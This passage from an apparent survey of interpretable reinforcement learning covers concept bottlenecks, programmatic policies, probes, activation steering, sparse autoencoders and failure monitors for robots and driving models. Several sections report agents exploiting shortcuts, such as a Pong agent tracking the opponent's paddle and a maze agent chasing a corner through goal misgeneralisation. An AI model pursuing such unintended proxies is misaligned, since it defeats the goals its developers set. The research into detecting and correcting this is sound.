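A person can intervene by overwriting the value of a concept. If the network wrongly estimates that the agent has no key, a supervisor can set the concept to true and the policy will choose its action again. The unit behind a concept usually holds a number that another function converts to a probability, and that number would have to be infinite to give a probability of exactly 1. Developers therefore set the unit to the 95th percentile of its usual values for "true" and the 5th for "false".

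Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots with two concept bottlenecks, which are layers whose outputs people can read. The first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The second applies fixed functions to this list to calculate, for example, the vertical distance between two objects or an object's speed. A small network learns to choose actions from the results, and the VIPER algorithm then copies it into a decision tree. Users can delete an object, a property or a function at any stage.

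These agents revealed the shortcut in Pong, where each side moves a paddle up and down to return the ball. A SCoBot had learned to play well, but when the researchers followed its tree for a particular state, they found that the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball. They also found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a slight delay, and that the two heights had a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may even have been the more reliable guide.

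To check this, the researchers made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. Both the SCoBot and ordinary deep agents trained on pixels fell to the level of random play. Importance maps had not revealed this weakness in the deep agents, because the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent playing Pong sensibly. The tree was more informative because it showed both which objects affected the agent and what the agent calculated from them.

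The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained again. The new agent could play with the opponent visible or invisible, and scored 17.5 points in the normal game, compared with 17.2 for the original SCoBot and 16.4 for the deep agent. It won without seeing its opponent by returning steep shots that are hard to reach. The repair was a single deletion, but a person had to recognise that the agent's rule was bad. The same deletion would have harmed the agent in a game where the opponent's position matters.

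SCoBots performed about as well as deep agents, or better, on all nine Atari games in the study. Without any human guidance, SCoBots scored 97 in Boxing and 32.8 in Freeway, compared with 90 and 33.6 for the deep agents. However, the SCoBots received nearly perfect object positions from the console's memory, while the deep agents worked from pixels. The researchers also added position errors and left 5% of objects undetected. Agents that used the same concepts but had a neural network instead of a tree handled this well in every game except Kangaroo. The trees relied more on the second layer than the networks did. Without it, they got worse in six games, because a tree can't easily calculate distances itself, whereas a network can.

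### When a concept carries something else

In a SCoBot, fixed code calculates each relation, so its value represents what its name describes. A unit in a learned bottleneck may also represent other things, because the training loss rewards it for encoding the concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other useful information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that this leakage undermines both the explanation and the interventions. If the "holding the key" unit also encodes the agent's position, a supervisor who corrects the unit will also change the encoded position.

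Leakage occurs in image classifiers. In one test, the model had to name the shape of an object in a synthetic scene, but its concepts covered only properties such as colour and size, which reveal almost nothing about shape. A standard bottleneck model still named the shape correctly 100% of the time, so its concept units must have carried information about shape. When a stricter version limited the units to little besides the concepts, accuracy fell to 30%.

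The stricter version adds a third term to the loss. In the simplest case, this term penalises the squared distance between each unit and a fixed target, which is +3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false. Two images with the same concepts then produce nearly the same unit values, and added noise obscures the remaining differences. With the strongest penalty, accuracy at identifying bird species fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. Almudévar and colleagues regard this kind of drop as a sign that the model has stopped using leaked information. Interventions also became more reliable. In the standard models, correcting many concepts could increase the error, because each correction also overwrote leaked information.

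None of this work involved training an agent, but training a policy also encourages leakage, because any extra information that raises the return is useful. Passing only a yes or no to the policy leaves much less room for leakage. It doesn't solve the problem in Pong, where the opponent's height was an accurate concept with no hidden information and served as a substitute for the ball only because the two moved together.

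### Choosing the concepts

Someone also has to choose which concepts the policy receives. The policy can't distinguish important situations if it has too few, and people can't read it if it has too many. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) automates this choice. In the paper, a concept is relevant if removing it would make the policy confuse states that need different actions. On the dry route across the six-tile floor, "in the top row" is relevant because it separates the start, where the robot should go up, from the tile above, where it should go right.

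Their method starts from a trained policy and compares pairs of states by the largest difference in the value of any action:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

It then looks for a fixed number of yes-or-no concepts such that states with identical concepts have similar values. If the values of any two such states differ by at most ε, the best policy using those concepts is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² worse than the best policy overall. This guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is smaller than the largest possible loss only if ε is below 0.005.

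The experiments are more encouraging. They kept a quarter of the available concepts and compared the method with three simpler ways of choosing them. When the concept values were always correct, the method beat the best alternative by 159% on cart-pole, 44% on a simulated insulin-dosing task, 28% in a grid world and 5% in Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong. When a network estimated the concepts, the method beat the alternatives by at least 58% on cart-pole and was optimal or nearly so in the other three environments tested. The method's concepts also made corrections more useful. After a simulated user corrected half the concepts, the grid-world policy earned 87% more reward than with the best alternative choice, but the difference in Boxing was only 0.5%.

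The method would probably not have caught the shortcut in Pong. It selects concepts that separate states with different action values, and in ordinary play the opponent's height separates them almost as well as the ball's height. Telling the two apart still requires a person or a modified game.

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, derives concepts from the agent itself. The method sorts a trained network's internal features into 64 clusters, then trains a new policy that receives only the number of the current cluster. On a 7 × 7 Go board, the new policy won about as often as the original. Pravetz then tested individual clusters by replacing the policy's moves with random legal ones whenever a given cluster was active. Disabling cluster 16, which was active in 15.4% of states, cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Disabling cluster 47 cut it only to 90.6%, even though that cluster was active in 33.0%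 of states, so how often a policy uses a concept is a poor measure of how much the concept matters.

In a separate test, replacing the current cluster with another changed the move 69.4% of the time. This is less informative, because the policy has no other input and the result mostly shows how often two clusters lead to different moves. The clusters also have no names, so a reader can look up what the policy does in cluster 16 but not what kind of position the cluster represents. The AI Clinician's table of 750 patient states has a similar problem. Repeating the clustering with a different random seed grouped many positions differently. The opponent was also weak, since another agent that treated every position as the same concept beat it 98% of the time. The method failed in Breakout, where the score per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as random play. The clusters described single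 frames, which don't show which way the ball is moving.

### Programs found by search

Abhinav Verma and colleagues introduced programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, or PIRL, in 2018. A person defines a small programming language for the task, and a computer searches for a good policy among the programs that can be written in it. The choice of language determines which policies are possible and whether people can read them. The researchers first trained a neural policy to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for programs that behaved like it. The resulting programs drove more smoothly than the neural policy and transferred more easily to new tracks.

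Later methods search without a neural guide. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, apply one called ProRL to job-shop scheduling, where each job is a series of operations on particular machines and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Factories often use simple rules for this, such as doing the shortest task first. ProRL learns a program that decides which rule to use at each step. One of its programs, with the names written out, is:

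```
if 1.00 + 0.79*load - 0.84*free + 1.20*ready - 0.84*jobs - 1.84*tasks > 0:
    most_work_remaining()
elif -1.11 - 0.24*load + 1.66*free + 1.35*ready - 1.98*jobs + 1.46*tasks > 0:
    fewest_operations_remaining()
else:
    shortest_task()
```

The inputs `free` and `ready` are the shares of machines and operations available. The other three measure how evenly work is spread across machines (`load`), remaining time across jobs (`jobs`), and the shortest remaining operations (`tasks`). If all five are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the program prioritizes the job with the most work left. If `tasks` rises to 0.7, the first sum drops to −0.133 and the second is 0.307, so the job with the fewest operations left goes first.

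Suppose the factory manager wants short tasks to go first whenever fewer than a fifth of the machines are free. She can put a new test at the top:

```
if free < 0.2:
    shortest_task()
elif 1.00 + 0.79*load - 0.84*free + 1.20*ready - 0.84*jobs - 1.84*tasks > 0:
    most_work_remaining()
# the rest is unchanged
```

She now knows which rule the factory will follow in those states, and that the program will choose as before in all others. She would need a simulation to find out whether the jobs will finish sooner, because the new choices lead to different states later on. The effect of changing a weight would be harder to predict, because it would move the boundary between two rules everywhere.

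ProRL finds a program by alternating between making random changes to its structure and tuning the numbers in each candidate with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to select the next values to try. The table shows how much later the jobs finished than in the best known schedule, averaged over each test set. The PPO network chose from the same rules as ProRL, and the solver is a conventional optimisation program.

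| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | PPO | ProRL, 100 episodes | ProRL, 10,000 episodes | Solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 9.1% | 0.02% |
| 50 × 15 | 15.5% | 14.0% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 4.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

The 100-episode version trained in under a minute, while PPO took over an hour. Hu and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to the reward, which arrives only when the last job finishes. PPO has to work out which of many decisions led to it, whereas ProRL only compares the total rewards of whole programs. Some neural schedulers that build or improve schedules directly did better on the smaller problems. ProRL also trained a separate program for every problem, so these figures don't show how well a program would work on a new one, such as the next day's orders.

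In 2024 Yin Gu and colleagues used a similar approach, called π-Light, for traffic signals controlled by hardware with little computing power. They found programs using Monte Carlo tree search, which gradually concentrates on the most promising branches. An engineer who reads such a program can see whether the waiting time on a side street affects the signal.

When a good neural policy already exists, copying it into code may be faster. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) present INTERPRETER, which fits a tree to a trained policy and converts it into Python in a few minutes. They criticise earlier methods, including PIRL and iterative bounding, for being tested only on toy problems. INTERPRETER's nodes can test either a single input or the difference between two, such as the heights of the ball and the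 paddle. Comparing inputs matters on Atari games, where trees limited to single inputs never came close to the neural policies.

With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER's programs matched or beat the neural policies on six of eight Atari games and came close on the other two. The programs also matched the neural policies on the simulated half-cheetah and swimmer, but failed to control two walking and hopping robots. In these tests, weighting important states, as VIPER does, made little difference to how well a tree of a given size performed, contrary to what Bastani and colleagues found on their version of Pong. The difference tests or the way the researchers limited tree size may explain this.

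### Policies written by language models

A language model can write a policy in an ordinary programming language, so nobody has to design a restricted language for it. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to two-player games. The method keeps a growing collection of policies and calculates the mixture of them that is hardest to beat. It then gives a language model the rules of the game and the code or a summary of the main opponents, and asks for a Python program that beats the mixture. In some versions, the model revises its program based on the program's results. The new program joins the collection, and the cycle repeats 20 times. The standard version of this method trains a neural network at each step instead of asking a language model for a program.

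The researchers tested the final mixtures on 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from past competitions, and on 100 hands of a simplified poker game against three opponents. The table gives the average winnings and the loss to the hardest opponent.

| Game and method | Average winnings | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors: written code | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Rock-paper-scissors: neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |
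| Rock-paper-scissors: language model picks every move | 193.2 | 67.2 |
| Poker: written code | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Poker: neural networks | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Poker: near-optimal equilibrium strategy | 39.8 | 0.0 |

The rock-paper-scissors result is weak evidence about neural policies in general, because choosing at random would have broken even on average and the networks did much worse. In poker, the written code earned more than the equilibrium strategy because two of the three opponents were very predictable. One always called, and the other folded whenever it could. The equilibrium strategy is safe against every opponent but doesn't adapt to such habits.

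The best poker program adapts by estimating how often the opponent folds and how likely its own hand is to win, then calculating the expected profit from raising. Suppose the pot is 6, a raise costs 4 and the hand has a 20% chance of winning. If the opponent always calls, the raise earns 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2 on average, so the program shouldn't bluff. If the opponent folds half the time, the raise earns 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = 2.4 on average, so it should bluff. A reader can see from the code why the program bluffs against one opponent and not another.

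The best rock-paper-scissors program is harder to follow. It runs 32 predictors of the opponent's next move and weights each one's vote by the fifth power of its recent score, so a predictor that scores twice as high as another gets 32 times the weight. Each part is readable and has comments, but predicting the program's move by hand would mean keeping track of all 32 predictors. The language model's comments describe what the code is meant to do, which may differ from what it does.

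Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that their model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had probably seen strategies for such well-known games during training. The winners of the original rock-paper-scissors competitions also combined many predictors. The method may work less well on unfamiliar tasks, and it is unclear how to describe a game with a very large state, such as StarCraft, in a prompt. But the finished policy runs without the language model, and anyone can test or edit it like other software.

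## Reading and changing a policy's internal representations

People can read and edit a policy written as a short Python program, but for many tasks nobody has found one that performs as well as a neural network. Understanding a neural network policy requires studying the network itself. Its weights stay fixed after training, but each observation produces a new set of activations, the numbers that the network's units compute to turn the observation into an action. Researchers can record these activations and overwrite them while the policy runs.

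### Probes and causal tests

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from a network's activations. The researcher runs the policy, records the activations g for each observation, and labels each observation with the right answer, such as whether a door is open. The probe then gives every possible answer k a score

l_k = w_k · g

which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights w_k until the right answer usually gets the highest score. The policy itself does not change.

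A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the policy acts. If the concept is easy to work out from the observation, the probe may be computing it rather than reading it from the policy's activations. Researchers check for this by training a second probe on the raw observation or on the activations of an untrained network. If the original probe beats these controls, the policy's activations contain information that predicts the concept, but the policy may not use it. The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept. In Pong, a probe for the ball's height could succeed on an agent that tracks only the opponent's paddle, because the paddle follows the ball.

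A causal test therefore has to follow. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two observations that differ in one respect and copies some activations from the second run into the first. If the action changes, those activations carried information about the difference, and the policy was using it. Ablation sets activations to zero. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations, or sets one activation to a chosen value, to produce a particular behaviour.

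Changing a policy's activations to test whether it uses a concept can give misleading results. If the change has no effect, the policy may still use the concept, because the network may also represent it elsewhere. A large change may disrupt the policy simply by creating activations that never occur in normal use, so researchers compare its effect with that of random changes of the same size.

### The maze agent

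*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking agents, a 3.5-million-parameter network trained with PPO. Because of goal misgeneralisation, the agent often went to the top right corner instead of the cheese.

In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner fork, the agent reached the cheese 71% of the time, so it had not simply learned the wrong goal. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted with 82% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after accounting for path length, which suggests that the agent responds to how close the cheese looks on the screen.

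A layer about halfway through the network produces 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. By looking at these grids, the researchers found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those from other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure would be zero if the channels affected behaviour only through the cheese's position, so they must also carry something else that weakly influences the route.

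The layer has 32,768 activations in total, and changing one of them was often enough to redirect the agent. The researchers set a single value in one cheese channel to +5.5, and the agent frequently walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Sometimes it ignored the edit instead. To measure this, they took the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the policy gave to each step of the direct path to a target and calculated

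(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

which is a kind of average probability per step. Across all the squares of 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At a constant 0.695 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move less than 3% of the time, though it could still arrive after turning back.

Placing real cheese on the target square attracted the agent more strongly than either edit. If the cheese's position could affect behaviour only through the 11 channels, editing them should have worked about as well. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking mechanisms that they did not find. The edit itself may also explain part of the gap, since one large number only roughly imitates the pattern that real cheese produces. Either way, an engineer could not rely on switching off these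 channels to stop the agent from chasing cheese.

The researchers also made a steering vector by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it had no effect. Adding and subtracting a steering vector therefore don't necessarily have opposite effects, and each use needs its own test.

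### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Unlike objects on the screen, a plan exists only inside the agent. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a Sokoban agent trained by reinforcement learning without an explicit model of the game. The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board, and runs all three layers three times before each move.

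They probed for two concepts at each square: the direction of the agent's next move onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept is labelled up, down, left, right or never. Researchers can only label the squares once the episode is over, so a successful probe predicts the agent's future behaviour.

Each probe received only the 32 activations for one square, and a control probe received the raw observation of that square. The probes on activations did far better. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input helped the control a lot but the activation probes very little, so the network apparently stores its plan for each square in that square's activations. When the researchers drew the predicted directions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually joined into routes from boxes to targets. Forcing the agent to wait five steps before moving made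 the predictions more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was still improving its plan.

For the causal test, they added the probe's own weights for answer k to the activations of a square:

g′ = g + w_k

Suppose a square had only two activations, 0.5 and 0.2, and the weights for "up" were 2 and −1. The score for "up" would be 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. Adding the weights to the activations would change them to 2.5 and −0.8 and raise the score to 5.8.

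The researchers built levels with a short and a long route for either the agent or a box. Without intervention, the agent chooses the short route. They added the "never" vector along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these vectors with vectors of similar size from untrained probes, over 200 levels of each type.

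| Layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors' success rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points for the agent's route at layer 3, so some of these vectors must have redirected the agent quite often. The probe vectors were much more consistent. The evidence that the agent uses these representations is strong, except perhaps for box routes at layer 1.

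Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how another trained copy of this architecture builds its plans. They needed no probe, because single channels already represent the plan. A high value in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will move right. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 represent routes. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

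A plan starts as a few marked squares beside the boxes and targets. Small grids of weights, called kernels, then extend the marks square by square, forwards from each box and backwards from each target. The kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn a corner, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight on. Walls produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the route, erasing its last few steps and leaving room for an alternative. If two routes remain for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route stays active. When the researchers removed the weights that connect two such channels, both routes stayed active.

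Knowing this mechanism let the researchers change the agent in ways that training had not. After they multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. The mechanism also explains why the agent prefers short routes. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, but the route channels don't represent length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. They found the same kinds of kernels in four other trained copies, although they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels in the copy they studied most closely.

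Taufeeque and colleagues also criticise probes for finding "a predictive, not causal representation", because a probe gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. They tried to force a different next move at 10,000 moments of ordinary play. Editing the box channels directly worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a probe. That 20.7% came from a very different test than the 98.8% in the table. Bush and colleagues repeated their change over many steps in levels with an obvious alternative route, whereas many of the ordinary moments came while the agent was pushing a box, when the channels for its own movement have no influence.

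### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a much larger system. It normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, but the network also plays strongly without search. The version researchers have studied has 109 million parameters and learned by copying the results of searches by an earlier model rather than directly from reward, so evidence about it applies only indirectly to reinforcement learning. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to study than most networks of its size.

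In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether a chess network considers future moves or only recognises promising patterns. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. Each puzzle has one winning line, in which the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

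For activation patching, they made small changes to each position, such as removing a piece, and kept those that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding those directly involved in the change or the first move, reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

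They also found a component that appears to carry this information back to the first move. An attention head controls how much each square draws on every other, using 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. In one head in layer 12, zeroing the number that links the third move's square to the first move's reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 had much less effect. Finally, a probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

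These results come from puzzles chosen because they seem to require look-ahead, and they concern a single line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the seventh move, where probes still did better than on an untrained network but were not very accurate. The results depended heavily on the type of position. For example, the layer 12 head mattered most when the line ended in checkmate. In positions where Leela had no clear preference between two good first moves, disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as expected if the network weighs both.

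Probes could read the opponent's replies from the activations, but patching the squares where those replies landed had little direct effect unless one of the player's own moves landed there too. The network may use this information in a way that changing one square at a time doesn't reveal, or it may not use it at all. Cruz does not claim to have settled whether Leela plans or has learned sophisticated pattern matching.

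Even if Leela does plan, the plan doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations after each layer directly to the part of the network that selects a move, skipping the remaining layers. This gives the move Leela would have made if its computation had stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but no longer did by the final layer. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, almost half of which end in checkmate.

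They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the look-ahead largely intact. The third move's square was still unusually important, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The correct move was usually a sacrifice, a check or a capture, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. The last few layers also shifted towards safer moves in ordinary positions.

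To test whether this caution caused the errors, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles and raised the share solved in a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. But it also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so part of the benefit is probably because bold moves tend to win puzzles. The experiment shows that caution contributes to the errors, but not exactly how it displaces each solution.

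Leela is trained to agree with a search, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average, so the training objective was not at fault. The network had most likely learned a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games and applied it in positions where it doesn't. Someone who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have wrongly predicted that the network would choose the correct move in these positions.

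### Finding concepts without choosing them first

Every probe starts with a concept that a researcher has thought of, but researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts without specifying them in advance. Sparse autoencoders are useful because a single unit in a large network often responds to several unrelated things. A network can represent more concepts than it has units if each concept has its own direction, meaning a particular combination of activations, and the directions overlap. This is known as superposition.

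A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the policy's activations x from a list of learned directions uᵢ, called features:

x̂ = c + Σ αᵢuᵢ

The strengths αᵢ are never negative, and c is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero. Suppose a layer has two units, c is zero, and the learned directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) equal 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, which makes the second term 7λ. They also equal 5 times the third direction, which makes it only 5λ, so training favours the single-feature description. If that feature is active only when, say, the gripper holds a bowl, a person can name it.

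*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a small agent that learned first by imitation and then by actor-critic reinforcement learning. The agent sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules, and must work out which one applies from whether the game accepts its moves. It usually tries one rule and switches if the game rejects the move. One feature was active when the agent put a circle in bucket 1 at the start of an episode, a guess that is right about half the time.

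The groups of features matched their concepts less closely than such examples suggest. Whenever the agent chose a given bucket, at least one feature in the matching group was active, but the agent chose that bucket in only 51% of the cases where any of those features was active. The researchers also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores, which encourages features that match actions. They did not test whether changing a feature would change the agent's behaviour, so the names describe only when the features are active.

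### Robots

Most recent work on reading and changing the internal representations of robot policies has used vision-language-action models such as OpenVLA and π0.5, which learn from recorded demonstrations. The methods also work on robot policies trained with reinforcement learning, because they need only a network's activations, but the findings may not hold for those policies.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a method that names features by a fixed rule. The researchers first list concepts such as "the robot has grasped the bowl" and "the gripper will close next". A feature gets a concept's name only if the concept is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active, and it keeps the name only if this also holds in new episodes. On OpenVLA, the names had to hold for starting positions and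 a task not used in the naming. No individual unit of the network passed this test for any concept.

The feature names could explain why a robot's gripper closes short of a bowl. If the feature for closing the gripper is active but the one for being near the bowl is not, the policy started closing the gripper too early. If both are active, the policy's estimate of the bowl's position was probably wrong. These two failures look the same from outside but need different fixes.

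To test the features causally, Ahmed and colleagues clamped one at a high value while the simulated robot ran. With OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of 14 movement concepts, while clamping random features had little effect. With π0.5, the arm moved along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Clamping the feature for moving in the positive x direction cut the share of such steps from 36% to 6%. The feature's name had correctly predicted the robot's movements in normal operation, but an operator using it to steer would have sent the arm the wrong way.

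MIND also raises an alarm when the named features depart from their usual pattern in successful attempts. Researchers measure such alarms by the probability that a failed attempt gets a higher score than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. With π0.5 in simulation, MIND scored 0.991 and a monitor using all the activations scored 0.988. MIND raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, half as many as the other monitor. On a physical robot, MIND's main version scored 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, neither reliably better than chance. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the recordings contained little of the failure. MIND's written diagnoses named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about as often as a simple mechanical rule.

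MIND's alarms for π0.5 typically came 10 steps after the failure had begun, which may be too late to save the attempt. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) set a harder test using OpenVLA in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*. They restarted the simulator from saved moments in failed attempts and let the policy try again, to find the point of no return after which it almost never recovered. Before that point, sparse features scored 0.71 and raw activations 0.65, a difference well within the margin of error.

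An alarm set to catch 88% of failures before the point of no return also went off in 64% of successful attempts. A stricter setting reduced false alarms to 14% but caught only 33% of failures in time. Of the 30 attempts in which one feature was most active, 29 failed. The feature tended to be active while the robot hovered almost motionless near an object. Rogers and colleagues did not clamp it, so its activity may be a result of the robot getting stuck rather than a cause.

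Researchers disagree about whether these features represent general concepts. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a 2026 study by Aiden Swann and colleagues found that most features were memorised, or active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. At most one in ten features was general, and on OpenVLA fewer than one in 200 were. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this result to Swann's method, which averaged the activations for all parts of the image, the instruction and the coming action before fitting the autoencoder, while their own method treats each part separately.

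MIND's features pass a fair test of generality, and two autoencoders trained from different random starting points shared more than 80% of their named features. However, MIND discards any feature that fails its naming test, and many of the discarded ones could be memorised. The two results would conflict directly only if both teams measured the share of general features in the same way.

### Driving

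Memorisation is also a concern in driving, where recordings contain many similar frames from the same journey. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, fitted sparse autoencoders to two driving models, GTRS and iPAD, that learned from recorded drives rather than by trial and error on the road. Both models propose paths for the car and score them. When choosing the autoencoder for GTRS, the researchers marked down versions whose features made it easy to tell which recording a frame came from. They chose 256 features because an autoencoder with more risked memorising particular scenes and spread simple facts, such as the car's speed, over several features.

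A strongly active feature can count against the path the model chooses. In one scene, a feature for the yellow markings at left turns was highly active, but it lowered the score of the path straight ahead, which the model chose anyway. A saliency map would show that the markings mattered, but not which path they counted against. When the researchers removed the input from iPAD's rear camera, none of the features changed, so the model had apparently learned to ignore that camera.

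GTRS gives each path separate scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress. Motzkus and Bernhard set individual features to their average value and measured how much each score changed. Several features respond to a car ahead, and these strongly affected the collision scores of paths likely to hit it, as they should. But one of them also affected the traffic-light score. In the recordings, a car close in front often means a queue at a junction, so the model had learned to use the car as a cue for the light. That cue could fail when the car has stopped for another reason or when there is no car in front.

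Motzkus and Bernhard report that suppressing features associated with errors made the policy better at avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights, without retraining. Suppressing a feature everywhere is risky if it is also useful. For example, removing the car-ahead feature would stop it from distorting the traffic-light score, but would also remove information needed to calculate the collision scores. A safer repair would cut only the connection between that feature and the traffic-light score, which is possible in GTRS because it calculates each score separately.

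## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation can describe a policy correctly and still be useless to the person who reads it. An engineer may misread a saliency map, or may understand it and be no better at finding faults in the policy. Only experiments with people can reveal this, and they are uncommon. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), only 16 of which included a user study.

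### What a study can measure

The most common test is to have people predict the agent's next action. Answers are easy to score, but Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that an agent may take hundreds of actions to reach its goal, so someone can predict the next one without knowing the goal. The test also can't be used with explanations that mention the next action, because they would give away the answer. Researchers can instead train several agents on different rewards and have people identify which goal an agent is pursuing.

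Other tests are closer to an engineer's job. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) evaluates the ASQ-IT clip-search tool by having participants find the event that makes a simulated car switch from driving normally to a policy that tries to hit other cars. Yael Septon and colleagues showed people two agents trained on different rewards and had them choose the better one. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tests the more demanding task of correcting an agent. People give demonstrations to a robot that has learned the wrong reward, and the researchers retrain the robot's reward on those demonstrations and score the resulting behaviour by the true reward.

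Trust is calibrated if people rely on an agent when it is right and step in when it is wrong. Suppose a driving policy makes mistakes in 10 of 100 situations. A supervisor who takes over in exactly those 10 has calibrated trust. A supervisor who never takes over may report more trust but misses all 10 mistakes.

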